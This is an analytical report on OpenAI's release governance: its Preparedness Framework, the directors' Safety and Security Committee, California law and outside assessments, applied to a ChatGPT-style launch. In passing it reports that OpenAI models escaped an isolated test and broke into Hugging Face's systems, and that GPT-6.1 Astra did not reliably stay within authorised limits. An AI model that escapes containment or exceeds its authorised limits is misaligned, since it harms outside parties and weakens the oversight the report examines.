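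GPT-4 is the best evidence that OpenAI did not always hurry. OpenAI held back the model, its strongest, for months after training it, even though Microsoft was impatient. Forecasters had advised OpenAI to wait even longer. It could wait partly because it had ChatGPT on the market by then.

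## Would a launch like this be decided differently now?

If OpenAI had a chatbot like the first ChatGPT ready today, its chief executive could probably still decide to launch it within two weeks without asking the directors. OpenAI now has written rules for reviewing releases, and a committee of directors can stop one. But the rules depend mostly on how dangerous a model is, and GPT-3.5 was much too weak to trigger them. A free chat page for one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2026 would get far more scrutiny.

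### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a year after it launched ChatGPT. Version 2, from April 2025, seems to be the latest available. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological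 threat. It is Critical if it could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and even while developing a Critical one.

A release that falls under the framework goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper research first, such as tests by outside experts.
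3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what protections exist, how well they work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or somebody he designates, makes the final decision.

The group only advises the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can reject its recommendations. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", because the leadership can decide without it. So Altman would still have the final say among the executives, as he probably did in November 2022.

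But he would find it harder to overrule people quietly. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations. In 2022, some safety staff reportedly did not know ChatGPT had launched.

OpenAI's rules also allow it to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it summarised the rule as permission to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

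A rumour like the one about Anthropic would not meet those conditions. But Altman would not have needed the exception in 2022, because it concerns safeguards and he was changing the launch date. The framework does not stop a chief executive from bringing a launch forward to beat a competitor.

### The directors' power to stop a release

The strongest new check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company under the nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose written into its founding documents. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, but only after OpenAI made commitments about who would control safety.

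In its memorandum with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) recorded that the committee can order safety measures and even stop a release altogether, including when a model is within the risk thresholds and could otherwise go out. That exception matters most for a product like ChatGPT, because the directors could stop it without showing that it was High or Critical. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power.

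OpenAI also agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. What this means in practice is less clear. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", and the Preparedness Framework had said only that the committee would have "visibility into processes" and could review decisions, which the full board could reverse. This sounds more like a right to step in than a vote on every release. The contract between the nonprofit and the company should settle the question, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to give it to anyone except the attorney general.

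The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security, members of both boards must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one other director served only on the nonprofit's board.

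Kolter's access would have helped little in 2022. The committee can halt a release only if it knows that one is coming. His access lets him hear what executives tell the company's directors, but the executives told none of the non-executive directors about ChatGPT before its release.

It could solve this fairly easily with a standing request for a list of every planned public launch, because OpenAI allows it to demand reports from the leadership "as necessary". No such request seems to be public.

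Critics disagreed about how much the 2025 agreement had achieved. Not for Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, still thought the result went against OpenAI's charitable mission. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, partly because of the power to halt a model. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

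Weissman's argument is a little hasty. The old board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though the dismissal didn't last, and executives may change a plan because they know a committee could block it. He is right that a power nobody has visibly used is hard to evaluate. One difference from 2022 is that OpenAI must now warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes about the agreement.

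### Disclosure and outside review

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report before they release a powerful AI model that is new or substantially modified. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Enterprise DNA, a consultancy. In the report, developers must state the model's uses and restrictions, summarize the catastrophic risks they assessed, and describe the role of outside evaluators, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

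These duties would have been new to OpenAI in 2022, when its nonprofit did not yet have a written whistleblower policy. But the law does not require a developer to ask permission for a release, although it must explain it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, explains how the company complies with this law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers somewhat smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, a year after the dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion rating. But OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still "exploratory", and the company thinks monitoring after release may work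 better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI commits not to release the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, and it makes that judgement itself. The directors on the Safety and Security Committee see material changes to the governance framework, but OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how it decides on releases.

No American law seems to require a company to get government approval before releasing a chatbot to the public. OpenAI has accepted some outside scrutiny under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine the company's work from the inside.

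The assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For example, Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This is far more access than the outside groups who tried to break ChatGPT are known to have had. But the assessors' job is to investigate and publish, and there is no sign that they can block a release.

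### Astra and the other releases of 2026

The best evidence of how OpenAI now behaves comes from Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and internal tests run "over the past few days".

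OpenAI paused its internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It had another reason to be careful because in July its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

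On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra*. It wrote that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began the release two days later with a limited set of organisations, and most other users were to follow within days. It reserves the strongest cyber abilities for defenders and researchers it has vetted.

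The thresholds affected what OpenAI did. It stopped valuable work because of a test result, and it divided the release according to what different users could do with the model, whereas in 2022 it gave everyone the same chatbot at once.

The rules also proved flexible. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But in August 2026, with Astra close to release, it was still rewriting the framework, and it does not seem to have published a new version before confirming the rating. It did set out safeguards for Critical models in its September announcement. OpenAI was therefore partly writing the standard while deciding whether Astra met it. Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the start of the release.

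Under the framework, the decision to release Astra belonged to Altman or someone he designated. OpenAI's announcements are vaguer about who decided. It wrote in August that the evidence "led us to conclude" that the model might be Critical, and "us" could mean the executives, the Safety Advisory Group or both. There is no clear report that the Safety and Security Committee voted on the release or demanded changes to it. The directors may have been closely involved in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether they approved the plan or were only told about it.

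Reuters reported in September 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best sign that a launch can now fail an internal check. The reported problem was the model's behaviour rather than a new level of ability, so executives can evidently stop a release for reasons other than the thresholds. The report attributes the decision to the company without crediting the directors.

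GPT-5.6, an earlier model, first appeared in a limited preview. OpenAI also called ChatGPT a preview, but did not cap the number of users.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current procedure. A model now passes through research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or abandon the release. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" check them, wording that leaves OpenAI some room to skip the group.

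OpenAI employees use a model in their real work before its public release, and the company reviews any warnings its monitoring systems raise during that time. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. This tests a model much better than emailing 50 friends and relatives, but it still would not have shown how many members of the public wanted a chatbot.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doubts that OpenAI's habits have changed enough. On 16 November he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability",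 according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and pointed to its new safeguards and published investigations, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. They concern testing rather than a public launch, so they are little direct evidence of how OpenAI would handle another ChatGPT. But a year after negotiating the 2025 agreement, Bonta's office was suing the nonprofit that was supposed to keep the company safe.

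### The 2022 launch under today's rules

Suppose OpenAI had these rules in November 2022, and had already reviewed GPT-3.5 when developers got it that March.

| Question | Likely answer for ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| Would the model reach the High threshold? | No |
| Would the new chat page bring it under the Preparedness Framework? | Probably not |
| Would the Safety Advisory Group have to review it? | Only if the framework applied, though the group decides doubtful cases |
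| Would the Safety and Security Committee have to approve it? | Unclear, but probably not |
| Could the committee stop it? | Yes, if it knew |
| Would California require a public report? | Almost certainly not |
| Would a government agency have to approve it? | No |

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated release that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. One of its examples, "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", seems at first to describe ChatGPT. Extending access from paying developers to the public was a significant change.

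But the example applies only if the change makes the earlier reports on the model "no longer reasonably applicable". The ChatGPT launch probably would not have met that condition, because a Capabilities Report records what a model can do, and a chat page would not have enabled GPT-3.5 to design a weapon. OpenAI adds in a footnote that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have greatly increased. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 and scored about the same on standard benchmarks.

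The model was also far below the threshold. In April 2025, when GPT-3.5 was about three years old, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Somebody could argue that the audience changed the risk. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination when it is unclear whether a model is covered. This is an improvement on the confusion over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by the Deployment Safety Board. But somebody has to notice the doubt and raise it, and a team that saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview might well not have.

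The result would be different for a model that is already High. OpenAI can argue that such a model is safe partly because only trusted people have access to it. If OpenAI then put the model on a free public page, that argument would no longer hold and the old Safeguards Report would stop applying. The launch would require a new review even if the interface were as simple as ChatGPT's. This would apply to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, for example.

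The California answer depends on arithmetic. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

California's threshold is more than 300 times the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-3.5, but it is very unlikely to have been that much higher. Even a model above the threshold might not have needed a new report, since developers must report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and offering an existing model through a new web page does not count.

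Under European Union rules, OpenAI says it will update its report on a covered model if changes in how people use it or how OpenAI builds it into its systems materially increase the risk. A sudden move to a mass audience could count. But the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk only if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, about 30 times GPT-3's total, so this rule would probably not have covered ChatGPT either.

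OpenAI would probably publish something about the tests anyway, because it now issues system cards with its major models. Schulman's "limited evaluations" of ChatGPT's accuracy might then have reached the public on launch day. But publication would depend on the company's habits and its promise to disclose results for "major deployments", and executives who expected 50,000 users might not have considered ChatGPT major.

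### What executives still decide

OpenAI's present system is most like the capability-based rule among the three illustrative reporting rules compared earlier, and that rule probably would not have covered ChatGPT. Executives can still treat a first public product as an ordinary update if the model is familiar. They also choose the launch date, how many people get access and, in most cases, what to tell the directors beforehand.

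OpenAI's executives still have reasons to favour an early release. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed", and compared AI safeguards to seat belts and better roads, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. This is close to the case OpenAI made for iterative deployment in 2022, and executives could use it to argue for launching any model that falls below the thresholds.

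Most of the trouble ChatGPT caused in its first months, such as false answers, cheating in schools and a rush by competitors, falls outside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI deliberately limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it has other safety policies for lesser harms. But its two published frameworks do not require OpenAI to estimate how many people will use a product, or to check that the staff who deal with abuse could cope if the estimate were far too low.
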